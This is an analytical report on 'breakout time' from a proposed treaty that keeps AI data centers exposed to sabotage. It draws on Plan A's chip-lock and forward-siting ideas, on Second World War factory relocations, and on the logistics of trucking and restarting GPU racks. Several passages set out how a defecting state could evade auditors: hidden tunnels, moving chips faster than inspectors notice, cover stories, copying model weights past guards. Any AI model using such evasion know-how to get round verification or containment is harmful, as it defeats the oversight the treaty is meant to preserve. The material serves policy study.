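# Breakout time from a mutual vulnerability agreement on AI compute

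## What a vulnerability agreement is and what breakout time measures

A vulnerability agreement is a proposed kind of arms control treaty for artificial intelligence. The states that join promise to keep their main AI sites few, above ground, unfortified, and known to and within reach of the other side. If one party starts racing for a decisive lead, the others can destroy its computers. Breakout time is the time from a party's decision to cheat or leave until a rival can no longer set its AI program back decisively.

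No agreement of this kind is in force. The idea comes from people who think that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, may be only years away, and who doubt that the United States and China would trust each other's promises to develop AI slowly. The agreement's value depends heavily on how long a breakout takes compared with how quickly rivals notice and respond. A government gains little by attempting a breakout that takes three years if rivals reliably notice and act within three months. But if a breakout takes six weeks, the agreement gives almost no protection, and the party that honored it may end up worse off than if it had never signed.

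### Why the computers are the target

Developers train a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its day, by running a very large calculation on accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs. A large data center holds tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* defines "compute" as the data centers and chips required to train and run frontier systems.

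Training a model usually requires more communication between accelerators than running one. During training, the accelerators repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, for weeks or months. In the ordinary method they exchange those adjustments at every step, so developers prefer to keep them close together. Once the model is trained, one copy may occupy a single accelerator or a few dozen, and separate copies need little contact with each other. A state can therefore run a model on scattered machines on which it would have struggled to train one. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Anyone with that file and enough accelerators can run the model.

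Analysts measure compute in two units. The H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, an accelerator from 2022, and lets them add up different kinds of chips. The megawatt measures the electricity a site can draw. An H100 uses about 700 watts, but roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of servers, networking and cooling, so a 100-megawatt site can power about 70,000 of them. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same site holds more H100-equivalents after each refit.

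The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that a one-year delay in opening a 100-megawatt American data center costs more than $500 million over the site's life, or over 5 percent of its total value. This gives some idea of what a government loses when it takes accelerators offline to move them, but the figure is commercial, and a government that feared losing a race to superintelligence might pay many times as much.

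Compute suits arms control better than ideas or talent because inspectors can count it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers two ways to establish where chips are. Inspectors can visit, which could begin at once but requires access to the building, or the chips can carry hardware that attests to their location remotely. The chips are also concentrated. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that about 99 percent of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centers owned by big companies.

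### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that large AI projects already operate under the threat of sabotage by rival states. They called this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival close to a monopoly on superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival will succeed and dominate it, or will lose control of what it built. Either fear gives the state a motive to intervene early. It could start with spying or a cyberattack on a training run, and at the extreme it could bomb the data center. Expecting this, each government would hold back from an all-out bid for such a monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought this regime could be stable if states maintained it with measures such as clearly communicated steps of escalation,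 AI sites far from cities and transparency into data centers.

The argument for MAIM depends on sabotage working, so hardening AI compute against attack is destabilizing. Hardening nuclear missiles by putting them in silos and submarines usually has the opposite effect. A surprise attack can no longer disarm the country that owns them, so neither side has to fire in haste, and the missiles still threaten the other side's cities. In MAIM, the threat is to the accelerators themselves, so a government whose accelerators can keep running through an attack has lost its main reason for restraint. Hardening is also dangerous while it is under way, because a rival that sees a half-finished tunnel has a reason to strike before the accelerators are protected.

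Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that governments have to see what a rival's project is doing before they can deter it. A vulnerability agreement partly addresses both this problem and the problem of reaching a rival's compute. MAIM describes what states would do to one another without a treaty, whereas the agreement obliges each party to keep its compute visible and within reach of attack. Inspectors can then check whether a party has broken the agreement by digging to shield its compute.

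### Plan A and mutually assured compute destruction

The most detailed published design is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* announcement presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the plan's scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

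The deal consists mostly of verification. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a sympathetic account by a blogger who wrote a little of the plan, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips. They would also trace an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips and gather them in licensed data centers that the other side's auditors would inspect. Kokotajlo's group thinks the monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

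But such a slowdown creates a problem, because the world keeps building data centers while it lasts. In Kokotajlo's example, a country is one year away from superintelligence when it signs the treaty in 2029. By 2033 it owns far more compute and might be one month away. If the treaty collapsed then, the race would resume too fast for anyone to supervise, and the years of caution would have made its last stage worse. His group proposes that data centers built after the deal be destroyed if the deal collapses, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, said on Reserve's podcast *Buying Into the Singularity* that a breakdown should leave the world with less compute, and he conceded that this was maybe the most controversial part of the plan.

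Kokotajlo described two ways to arrange the destruction and would use both. In the first, which is technical, American chips would stop working if China stopped sending them codes, and Chinese chips would depend on codes from the United States in the same way. Engineers have sketched a lock like this, in which small security blocks on the chip each hold an allowance that starts at zero when the power comes on. A valid license adds to the allowance, each authorized operation uses some of it, and at zero the block shuts down logic that the chip needs to work. Many of these blocks would be spread across the chip, so a thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them.

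A government might worry that the other side had found a way around the lock, so a cruder method relies on geography. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its sites. If the deal broke down, Chinese forces could seize the ones in Mongolia and American forces the ones in Canada, but Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy the GPUs before the soldiers arrived. Neither side would then have the chips, and nobody would have fired missiles at Northern Virginia, where many American data centers now stand, close to Washington.

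This explains the odd choice of hosts. If the data centers were on a continent far from the rival, the accelerators might survive, either because the owner fought for them and won or because the rival decided that an expedition was not worth the trouble. Kokotajlo does not insist on Canada or Mongolia. He expects several countries to compete for the role because it would give them power of their own over the hardware, which he also sees as a likely source of quarrels in the negotiations.

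The destruction covers only new sites, so each side would keep roughly the compute it had before the deal, along with some agreed reserve stocks. That older compute could be a small share of the total, because Kokotajlo speaks of compute growing tenfold or even a hundredfold while the deal lasts. After tenfold growth, 90 percent of the total would be new, and after hundredfold growth, 99 percent would be.

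The combination also makes escape harder than either part would alone. A defector that trucked its accelerators out of Mongolia would still need Chinese codes for them, and one that broke the lock would still have its chips within a short march of the Chinese army. It has to solve both problems or build a second fleet of chips that never passed through the system. Whether a government would really destroy a rival's compute and lose its own in return is a separate dispute, covered with the comparison of breakout and response times.

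### The nuclear meaning of breakout time

The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear policy, where it means the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb if it abandoned all limits and used its existing plants to do so. For highly enriched uranium, the conventional amount is 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

American officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the nuclear deal of 2015, and the negotiators set out to extend it to at least a year. They did this by having Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. The year was meant to give other governments time to notice a dash for a bomb, argue about it and respond. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran rebuilt its program, and in 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that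 the breakout time had fallen to about 12 days. These estimates were based on Iran's equipment and stockpile, not its intentions, so a short breakout time does not show that a government plans to break out.

Much of this carries over to AI. Breakout time depends on what a state already has when it starts, and treaty drafters can lengthen that time by limiting what states are allowed to have.

The end point of nuclear breakout carries over less well to AI. Once a country has enriched its 25 kilograms, it can move the material elsewhere, and bombing the enrichment plant comes too late. A nuclear breakout estimate leaves out the work of building the bomb, but that work no longer depends on the centrifuges. Accelerators newly installed under a mountain, by contrast, have produced nothing yet. They need power and cooling for months to train a model, or for as long as anyone wants to run one, and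 a rival can keep attacking the power supply throughout. AI breakout time must therefore end when a rival can no longer do decisive harm, which depends on the rival's weapons as much as on the defector's engineering. An attack that sets the defector back six weeks is probably not decisive, but one that sets it back two years very likely is.

AI also has no equivalent of the 25-kilogram figure used in nuclear breakout estimates. Nobody knows how many H100-equivalents a state would need in its protected sites, and the number falls as algorithms improve. Kokotajlo offers a check on the more alarming guesses. If a hidden cluster of 100,000 GPUs could reach superintelligence in two years, the much larger declared data centers could get there in a few months, and the world would be in serious danger even if no one cheated. If progress needs huge amounts of compute, small hidden clusters matter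 less. Either view can be defended, but it is hard to argue that a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence quickly while the declared data centers would be slow.

### Hardened, dispersed or copied

A defector can put its program out of its rival's reach in three ways, which leave it with different capabilities. A *hardened* program keeps its accelerators together, under rock or concrete or behind strong air defenses, so the rival may be unable to destroy them even if it knows exactly where they are. The defector can still train large models in the ordinary way, but hardening requires the most construction of the three.

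A *dispersed* program spreads its accelerators over so many sites that destroying a few does not stop the work, though each building may be easy to destroy. Running models across many sites is fairly easy, but training one requires low-communication methods, in which the sites exchange updates rarely instead of at every step.

In a *copied* program, the accelerators at home may be destroyed, but the weights survive elsewhere, perhaps abroad. This is the closest AI equivalent to the truck full of uranium, because the product survives the loss of the plant. Copying is the fastest route but the least complete, since the copy preserves only what the model could already do and can't run without accelerators at its destination. Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, includes a partial barrier to copying. Connections out of the licensed data centers would be so slow that sending the weights over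 them would take decades, and guards would search people for drives. The barrier is meant to contain the AI systems, and a government determined to copy its own models might overrule the guards. In that case, the auditors' main contribution would be to raise the alarm.

A government could combine all of these routes, copying its weights in the first week and digging for the next two years. Each route needs its own estimate because one breakout time for "AI" would hide the difference in timing.

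### The race between escape and response

Response time is the time a rival needs to detect a violation, confirm it, decide what to do and act. A vulnerability agreement can deter breakout only if

detection + confirmation + decision + action < breakout time.

Action is mostly a military or technical matter, and planners can estimate in advance how long it will take. Subtracting this time from breakout time gives the response window, the time left to detect the violation and decide how to respond. In a hypothetical case where burying a useful share of a country's accelerators takes 18 months and an attack takes one month to prepare and carry out, the response window is 17 months.

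That overstates the time the rival gets, because breakout time starts with the decision to defect, which nobody outside sees. Detection can only begin with the first visible act, such as a new tunnel, a power line with no clear destination, or a shipment of chips that fails to arrive. If the planners in the example spend six months on surveys and drawings, 11 of the 17 months remain. A state that did the drawings years earlier, as permitted hedging, has a shorter breakout time and may need to keep very little of it secret.

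Inspection rules also change the calculation. Kokotajlo prefers continuous publication of research logs to monthly visits by auditors, since a developer could break the rules just after a visit and have a month before the next one. Live logs would cut that delay to almost nothing for activity inside a declared data center, but they would not help detect excavation elsewhere.

Open withdrawal and secret defection affect the terms of the inequality differently. If a government announces its exit, sends the inspectors home and starts moving chips, its rival can easily detect and confirm the breakout. The rival spends its time deciding what to do, which may be harder than expected if the treaty allowed the exit or the departing government has plausible reasons. Kokotajlo imagines a new American president who accepts his companies' assurances that superintelligence is now safe and tells them to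 proceed. In this scenario, other governments are unsure and do nothing.

In that story, the Americans leave the chips in the exposed data centers and sprint there, counting on finishing before anyone attacks or on the others hesitating to attack. Breakout time does not measure this kind of sprint, so a treaty with a long breakout time could still fail because of one.

When a state defects in secret, the agreement depends on detection. The AI Futures Project worked through a case in which the Chinese government hides smuggled GPUs beneath a hydroelectric station. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's estimate that the untraced 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. By that estimate, a cluster built only from untraced chips is a violation but hardly a breakout. It becomes one if the government can move chips there from the declared data centers faster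 than the auditors notice the empty racks. The speed of that transfer depends on how quickly a state can move heavy, delicate equipment and get it working again somewhere else.

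## How fast states moved and buried industry between 1941 and 1945

No government has tried to move an AI program out of a rival's reach, but several governments moved large parts of their arms industries while under attack during the Second World War, and historians have dated many of the steps. The Soviet Union sent factories east by rail ahead of the German army. Germany split up its aircraft plants and put its rocket production inside a mountain. Japan scattered its aircraft industry after the bombing had begun.

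Each move breaks down into four intervals: decision to departure, transit, restart at the new site, and recovery of full output. The intervals overlap, since the first trains may arrive before the last ones leave, but they show how long each part of the move took.

### The Soviet evacuation of 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, and within days the Soviet government was preparing to send factories east. *Industry and the Economy* (Harrison, 2008) counts more than 1,500 enterprises in the first wave, which lasted until the end of the year. A smaller wave followed in 1942. Nearly half of the factories went to the Urals and most of the others to the Volga region, western Siberia, Kazakhstan and central Asia. The factories filled about a million railway trucks in all.

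Other counts differ slightly, depending on what the historian includes. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943* gives 1,523 large enterprises, and Raisman (2026), in *Effectiveness of the work of the People's Commissariat of Railways*, gives 1,360 defense plants by January 1942. The European part of the Soviet Union had 31,850 urban industrial enterprises, so the evacuation took roughly one in twenty. But these were large enterprises, and Harrison estimates they held up to an eighth of all Soviet industrial assets.

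The Soviet government had no plan for the evacuation. Its doctrine was to stop an invader at the frontier, and according to *Barbarossa* (Harrison, 1992), it had become treasonous to suggest that an enemy might get any further. On the third day of the war Stalin set up a committee to organize the evacuation, and a handful of senior officials improvised the rest. They constantly struggled with timing, because moving a factory too early sacrificed weeks of production and moving it too late risked losing everything.

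The railways were the other bottleneck, because the same lines had to carry troops west. Raisman cites a check at Yaroslavl that found 204 wagons had stood idle for more than ten days, seven of them still loaded after more than 100 days. Much of their cargo was probably evacuation freight. In late December the government dissolved its Evacuation Council and moved the staff to a new committee for clearing stranded cargo off the railways.

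Arms production fell sharply while the factories were being moved. Soviet plants built more than 2,200 aircraft a month in the third quarter of 1941 and just over 1,000 a month in the fourth. Monthly output of medium and heavy tanks fell from 540 to 400. Harrison attributes this largely to the number of factories in transit, although supplies of steel, coal and electricity were also collapsing as the Germans took territory. Production rose again early in 1942. According to Ermolov's *Evacuation of Factories of Armor Industry in 1941* (2010), which is based on Soviet archives, all the main tank plants were building more by March than they had at their old sites. The slump in tank production therefore lasted four or five months.

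Tank plants had the highest priority, and other plants did much worse. Some factories evacuated in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers.

Historians disagree about whether the Soviet government should have moved so much. Raisman argues that it should have evacuated people and a few priority plants, and destroyed the rest in place. That would have cut the need for wagons by more than half. Many of the machines were obsolete, and Soviet industry could make over 10,000 new metal-cutting tools a quarter. Ermolov describes heavy losses but concludes that without the rescued machines and staff, the Soviet Union would have built far fewer tanks, and worse ones.

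Raisman's case on the railways is strong, but the point about replacement machines is weaker than it looks, because the factories that were supposed to replace the lost equipment were also producing less. Machine tool output fell by two fifths between the first and second halves of 1941. A state leaving a vulnerability agreement would face a similar choice between trucking its existing accelerators to a protected site and filling that site with new ones. New ones would be better only if the state could still get chips after the agreement broke down.

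### From Kharkov to Nizhny Tagil

Soviet engineers had designed the T-34 tank at Plant No. 183, a locomotive works in Kharkov. On 12 September 1941, as German armor was closing around Kiev, the government decided to move the plant to a railway car factory at Nizhny Tagil in the Urals. The factory had its own steelmaking and large halls not yet filled with equipment.

Ermolov calls the original plan well thought out but divorced from reality. Half of the plant's machines and workers were to leave Kharkov by 10 November. To keep the army supplied with tanks throughout the move, the other half would stay, build at least seven a day, and follow only once the first half was producing in the Urals. Planners allotted the plant 3,000 wagons and ordered two new furnaces at Nizhny Tagil and wooden houses for 40,000 people.

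The front gave way too quickly for an evacuation in two stages, so on 4 October the government ordered everything out by 15 October. According to History of War's *T-34 Medium Tank Production*, the first of 43 trains left on 17 September and the last on 19 October. German troops entered Kharkov six days later.

Most of the workforce never reached Nizhny Tagil. Of almost 18,000 workers at Kharkov's Plant No. 183 in 1940, 2,859 arrived, along with 1,456 of about 3,600 engineers and technicians. (History of War gives lower shares, 10 percent of the workforce and 20 percent of the engineers.) A larger share of the equipment arrived, but planners had expected 2,100 wagons from Plant No. 183 alone, and the Nizhny Tagil factory received about 1,500 wagons of evacuated equipment from all sources. On 30 December, 320 of the Kharkov plant's wagons were still missing, and Ermolov counts them as lost.

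Plant No. 183 completed its first 25 tanks in the Urals on 8 December, 87 days after the decision to evacuate and 50 days after the last train left. This overstates how far the factory had recovered, because the workers assembled these tanks from parts they had brought from Kharkov. Harrison writes that the Kharkov *tractor* factory was delivering tanks again after seven weeks, but this was probably Plant No. 183. The dates fit that plant almost exactly, and the government had divided the tractor factory's equipment among five other plants.

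Making tanks from scratch took longer. An order of 27 December, translated in Tank Archives' *Order of the People's Commissariat of Defense #80-Mss* (2019), required the plant to build 430 T-34s in January. Kharkov had built 939 in the second half of 1941 before it closed, or roughly 260 a month, so the order required far more than the old rate from a half-installed factory. The director lost his job in February because of the plant's difficulties. Ermolov suspects that he had rushed to unload machines from the trains and report them as running, without planning where they should stand. His replacement raised monthly output above the Kharkov level in March, about six months after the decision to move.

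By the end of February builders had finished housing for 20,000 people, half as many as planned, and much of it was dugouts. Many of the dugouts flooded in the spring, and some of the workers fled.

Other Soviet moves help separate the effects of haste from the time any such move takes. On 5 July, when the front was still some way off, the government ordered the diesel engine shop of Leningrad's Kirov works to Sverdlovsk, also in the Urals. Sixteen trains carried 1,022 pieces of equipment and the shop's entire staff. All had left by 23 July and arrived by 15 August. Ermolov considers this the best organized of the tank industry's moves. Even so, the new plant made only 204 of the 500 engines planned for 1941.

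Three plants in the Moscow area, which made light tanks and components, received a final order to leave on 19 October. They kept nearly all their equipment but brought only about 3,500 of their 11,500 employees. The merged factory built its first tank on 15 December, eight weeks after the order. The orderly departure saved machines, but it doesn't seem to have made the restart much faster.

The quickest start involved hardly any moving. The factory in Chelyabinsk, the Urals city that received the rest of the Kirov works, had been making T-34 components since the end of 1941. In the summer of 1942 the government ordered it to build complete T-34s, and the first was ready after 32 days, according to History of War. The factory already had the buildings, power, workers and most of the parts.

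### Germany goes underground

Germany began dispersing its aircraft industry in earnest as Allied bombing intensified in 1943. In March 1944, after heavy American raids on aircraft factories, the government set up the Fighter Staff, an emergency body with wide powers to repair plants, scatter production over many small sites and move some of it underground. German fighter output kept rising until the autumn. According to Harrison, Germany's total arms production tripled between the summer of 1941 and the summer of 1944.

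Dispersal appeared successful that summer, but an account quoted in Combined Bomber Offensive's *Allied bombing and German aircraft* (2015) describes how aircraft production had come to a standstill by the end of the war. The assembly plants had become hard to hit because they were small or underground, but they could no longer get engines and subassemblies from their suppliers, and central planning broke down.

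These two judgments are compatible. Dispersal protected the buildings but made the industry depend on moving parts between them, which worked until Allied bombers wrecked the railways. A dispersed AI program would have much less freight to move, but its sites would still need electricity and, for training, data links to one another. A rival that couldn't find every building might attack the power supply or the data links instead.

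The best documented move underground is that of V-2 production. The V-2 was the ballistic missile that Germany fired at London and Antwerp. On the night of 17 August 1943, British bombers hit the rocket research center at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. Eight days later, Wernher von Braun, the project's technical director, chaired a staff meeting that recommended building the missiles underground with concentration camp labor, according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville. The next day, according to *The Mittelwerk/Mittelbau/Camp Dora*, officials chose tunnels under the Kohnstein, a hill near Nordhausen in central Germany. The factory there became known as Mittelwerk.

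The builders extended and converted existing tunnels, which a state-owned company had been using as a fuel depot. The first 107 prisoners arrived on 28 August, two days after the site was chosen. According to the Mittelbau-Dora Memorial, there were more than 3,000 by the end of September and 6,800 by the end of October.

Sources differ over when the conversion ended. According to the memorial, the work was far enough along for missile assembly to begin by early January 1944, a little over four months after the decision. But the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp* describes the camp's first seven months as devoted entirely to the conversion, which would put its end in late March. Most likely, assembly started in one part of the tunnels while prisoners were still digging in another. The machinery had to come from Peenemünde and from two other V-2 plants that were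 not yet finished.

Production never caught up with the plan. By May 1944 the factory was making 400 missiles a month instead of the planned 1,000, according to Warwickshire Industrial Archaeology Society's *Camp Dora and the Mittelwerk*, which lists dust in the tunnels and probable sabotage among the causes. The University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Historical Background* puts the total by April 1945 at about 6,000. That averages 400 a month over the fifteen months from January 1944, or about 40% of the planned rate.

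The SS achieved this speed through forced labor that killed many prisoners. The University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Slave Labor* records that more than 10,000 prisoners dug for over six months. In the first months, many also slept in the tunnels. The SS sent about 60,000 people through the camp, called Dora and later Mittelbau, and its subcamps, and about 20,000 of them died. Anyone who uses four months as the time to convert a tunnel has to account for this forced labor.

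### Japan's late dispersal

Japanese factories stayed where they were for most of the war because the armed forces wanted aircraft immediately and a move would have interrupted deliveries. American B-29s began bombing the main aircraft engine plants in late 1944. Fewer than one in ten bombs dropped from about 30,000 feet fell within the target area, according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey, the American government's postwar study of the air campaigns. But the hits persuaded the Japanese that they would eventually lose every one of these plants, and they began to disperse them all at once.

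The tunnels and buildings meant for the machines were unfinished, and so were the roads and power connections. Engine production, already slipping for lack of alloy steel, collapsed. At the Mitsubishi engine works in Nagoya, dispersal had helped to cut output to 129 engines in March 1945. After a precise raid on 7 April, the works built only 15 that month.

Planning alone did not help much. The naval air depot at Hiro drew up elaborate dispersal plans but did not start moving until a year later, in January 1945. The war ended that August, before the industry recovered.

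It's hard to say how much of the collapse the dispersal caused, since bombs and shortages were also reducing output. Still, the moves took machines out of production in the months when Japan most needed them, and most of the machines had no working site to go to.

### Where the time went

| Case | Decision to departure | Transit | Restart | Recovery of full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharkov tank works, 1941–42 | 5 days to the first train, 37 to the last | Departures spread over 32 days; 320 wagons missing in late December | First tanks 50 days after the last train left | About three more months, to March 1942 |
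| Kirov diesel shop, 1941 | 18 days or less to the last of 16 trains | Last arrivals up to 23 days after the last departure | Planned for about two weeks after arrival | 204 of 500 engines planned for 1941 |
| V-2 production at Mittelwerk, 1943–44 | 2 days until the first prisoners arrived | Machinery came in while the conversion went on | About four months | 400 a month by May 1944, with 1,000 planned |
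| Japanese aircraft industry, 1944–45 | About a year from plan to first move at Hiro | Mostly short moves near the old plants | Delayed by unfinished tunnels, roads and power supply | None before the surrender |

Recovering full output took longest at Kharkov, and Mittelwerk was still far short of its planned rate four months after assembly began. At Hiro, in Japan, the longest delay came before anything moved. The Soviet journeys took only weeks, even on the congested railways of 1941.

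Only part of this time would count toward breakout. The Kharkov machines were safe once they reached the Urals, beyond the effective range of German bombers, so the slow months that followed only reduced Soviet tank production. Accelerators inside a finished tunnel may likewise be out of a rival's reach before anyone has connected them, but leaving them idle sets back the government's own program. A breakout estimate should therefore run at least until the accelerators are working again. The time from then to full output matters less, provided the protected site can do useful work at partial capacity.

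### How far the comparison holds

The wartime restarts were fast partly because machine tools could run in terrible conditions. The Stockholm School of Economics' *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance* includes a photograph of evacuated machines installed in the open air before the factory had walls. At Chelyabinsk, managers sometimes bolted machines down in half-built halls without concrete foundations. Parts of the Nizhny Tagil works had no roof at first, in a winter when temperatures fell as low as −40 degrees. The early tanks were poor but usable.

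Accelerators tolerate poor conditions much less well than the relocated Soviet machinery did. They need steady power and continuous cooling, and they shut down or fail if they lose either one. The construction that Soviet managers postponed would have to come first, so the 50-day restart at Nizhny Tagil is a bad guide to how long it would take to restart a data center. Construction times for modern data centers are a better guide.

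The lower weight of AI servers, however, would make them easier to move than the heavy machinery of 1941. One rolling mill from Mariupol filled 800 railway wagons, and a press from the same works weighed 2,300 tonnes. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers for 100,000 H100s would weigh some 1,600 tonnes, less than that press. Racks, cooling equipment and transformers would add a great deal, but a state could install those at the destination beforehand and move only the servers. Transit was already one of the shorter stages in 1941, and for servers it might take only days.

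The receiving site probably mattered most. Kharkov's machines went to a working factory with empty halls, and the builders of Mittelwerk started from existing tunnels, though they had to extend them. Japan had neither kind of site, and its effort failed. Three cases under such different pressures can't prove much, but they suggest that inspectors should worry less about trucks than about large, empty buildings with ample power.

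The wartime governments also had no treaty partner to deceive, so they could commandeer railways and announce what they were doing. On 31 October 1941, less than two weeks after the last train left Kharkov, a New Zealand newspaper reported, under the headline *Soviet Industry*, that Russia had moved many of its most important war factories east. The publicity did the Soviet Union little harm, because Germany couldn't reach the Urals. Distance would give a modern defector much less protection from missiles, so the rival would have reason to attack while the equipment was on the road. A defector that moved a few trucks at a time, with cover stories, to avoid such an attack would be slower than the wartime record suggests.

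On the other hand, a government at peace can choose when to start and prepare for years. It would not have to load equipment under shellfire, and it could keep its engineers, whereas Plant No. 183 lost most of its own. It might therefore avoid much of the chaos that slowed the recovery at Nizhny Tagil.

War gave managers an urgency and a control over people that are hard to reproduce. Vasilii Emel'ianov, an official whom Stalin sent to oversee tank building at Chelyabinsk, recalled that a large press would normally take four to six months to set up. The managers put camp beds in the hall so that work could go on without the usual breaks, and the press was running within two weeks. This account comes from a memoir, as retold by Harrison, and may be exaggerated. Part of that speed came from fear of the German army, and a modern government that believed it was racing for superintelligence might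 inspire a similar fear in its engineers. It couldn't match Mittelwerk's pace without forced labor, although tunneling machines can replace some of the workers.

A defector would also face the problem that the two-stage plan for Kharkov was meant to solve, which was how to keep production going during a move. Moving half of its accelerators at a time would let the other half keep training and running models, but the move would take longer and leave the remaining machines exposed after the rival had noticed. Moving everything at once would stop the defector's AI work until the machines restarted, while the rival's data centers kept running. The Soviet government wanted continuous production but abandoned that goal within a month, when the German advance left no time for the second stage.

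## Moving accelerators and restarting them at new sites

A government could truck 100,000 accelerators from its exposed data centers to a new site in a week or two. Preparing the site would take longer, because companies usually need months or years to install the power and cooling. But the government can leave the accelerators running where they are until the new site is nearly finished, so it might lose only a few weeks of computing in a move that takes a year.

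### The load

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), calls Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 the most common design for the largest AI data centers of 2026. It is a steel cabinet, or rack, 60 centimeters wide and taller than a door. According to Nvidia's *Hardware* guide, each rack holds 18 compute trays with four accelerators each, or 72 in all. At that density, 100,000 accelerators fill about 1,390 racks.

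Nvidia says each rack draws about 120 kilowatts, and the server maker Supermicro says 125 to 135. HPE lists its version with the newer GB300 chips at 132 kilowatts, with peaks of about 155. At 130 kilowatts each, the racks draw about 180 megawatts. Cooling and other building loads add perhaps 15 percent, which brings the site to a little over 200 megawatts. For comparison, Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 GB200 chips on more than 200 megawatts in December 2025.

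TechRadar gives the weight of a GB200 rack as 1.36 tonnes, and HPE gives 3,300 pounds, or 1.5 tonnes, for its own rack filled with coolant. The whole load therefore weighs between 1,900 and 2,100 tonnes. A large truck carries about 20 tonnes, enough for 13 filled racks, but ten is a safer number once crates and padding are included. At ten racks per truck, the move takes about 140 truckloads.

### From shutdown to the loading dock

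Operators would first save a checkpoint (a complete copy of the partly trained model) and stop the job. Developers already save checkpoints frequently because hardware fails during long training runs. Nvidia (2025) describes software that saves checkpoints quickly and restarts the job after a fault. A planned shutdown should therefore lose very little finished work.

Next, crews cut the power and disconnect the cooling. In these racks, liquid runs through pipes to metal plates on the chips. Crews would probably drain the liquid before the journey, since it adds weight and could leak or freeze on the road.

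Disconnecting the cables is more tedious. Each rack contains four cartridges with over 5,000 copper cables that link its accelerators, and these can stay in place if the rack is moved whole. The cables between racks have to be unplugged. Nvidia's manual lists seven networks, and on the one that carries training traffic, each compute tray has four ports, one per accelerator. For 100,000 accelerators, that means 100,000 cables, not counting those between switches. A government in a hurry would leave the cables between racks behind and lay new ones at the destination before the racks arrived.

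The best-known rushed move of a working server hall is Twitter's, from Sacramento in December 2022. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, who had just bought the company, a manager estimated that the move would take six to nine months. Musk's team then removed more than 700 racks in three days. At that pace, removing 1,390 racks would take six days. The Twitter racks weighed more than a tonne each, so they are a fair comparison for lifting and loading, but they had no liquid cooling to disconnect.

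The rushed move left Twitter's service unstable for about two months, partly because its software still contained some 70,000 references to Sacramento. Musk later called the move a mistake. An AI training cluster should suffer less from such problems because few outside services depend on its accelerators, although the accelerators depend heavily on one another. A cluster that serves a model to millions of users would be harder to move.

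Trucks take a day or two to carry the racks 1,000 kilometers. Seventy trucks making two trips each could move all the racks in about a week. Loading and driving overlap, and technicians can start installing the first racks while others are still plugged in at the old site.

### Restarting in a finished hall

At the new site, crews roll each rack into position, connect it to power and coolant, plug in the network cables and check for leaks. Then they start the machines in a set order and test them. At this stage, crews may find faults that the journey caused or that no one noticed at the old site.

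Accelerators can be installed and started quickly if the hall is already finished. Nvidia said in October 2024 that training at Colossus, xAI's Memphis data center, began 19 days after the first rack arrived. At Abilene, the first Nvidia chips arrived in June 2025, and 100,000 were running about six months later. But builders there were still finishing halls, so rack installation was not the only thing limiting the pace.

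The move in the example takes five to eight weeks, allowing one week to organize it, one or two to carry it out and three to five to restart the accelerators. This is close to a minimum, and it requires an empty hall with 200 megawatts of power and liquid cooling. A state would have to build the hall in advance, which counts among the permitted preparations. Without one, the racks could not be installed until much later.

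### Why power and cooling set the pace

The power and cooling equipment around a large data center takes up a lot of ground. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes substations full of transformers, rows of backup generators, chillers and cooling towers. Moving the racks would leave all of this behind. A government could dismantle and move the equipment too, but the accelerators would then sit idle until it was running at the new site.

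Cooling alone is a large job. One of Supermicro's larger coolant pumping units handles 1.3 megawatts, or ten racks, so the example's 1,390 racks would need about 140 units. Supermicro also sells units for buildings without a cooling tower or water supply, which transfer heat from the liquid to the air. These help with a few racks, but 1,390 racks would release as much heat into the room as 120,000 household space heaters, and the site would still need a way to remove it from the building.

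Electricity usually takes longer still. Phillips-Robins and colleagues examined 20 American projects for which the research group Epoch AI had recorded start dates. Projects that generated their own power on site took an average of 13 months to begin operating, and those that waited for the grid took 25. These averages include some planned dates. The researchers raised their estimates to 18 and 30 months because the sample probably favored fast projects and the queues have grown since. They also assumed another year between first operation and full capacity, even for a 100-megawatt site.

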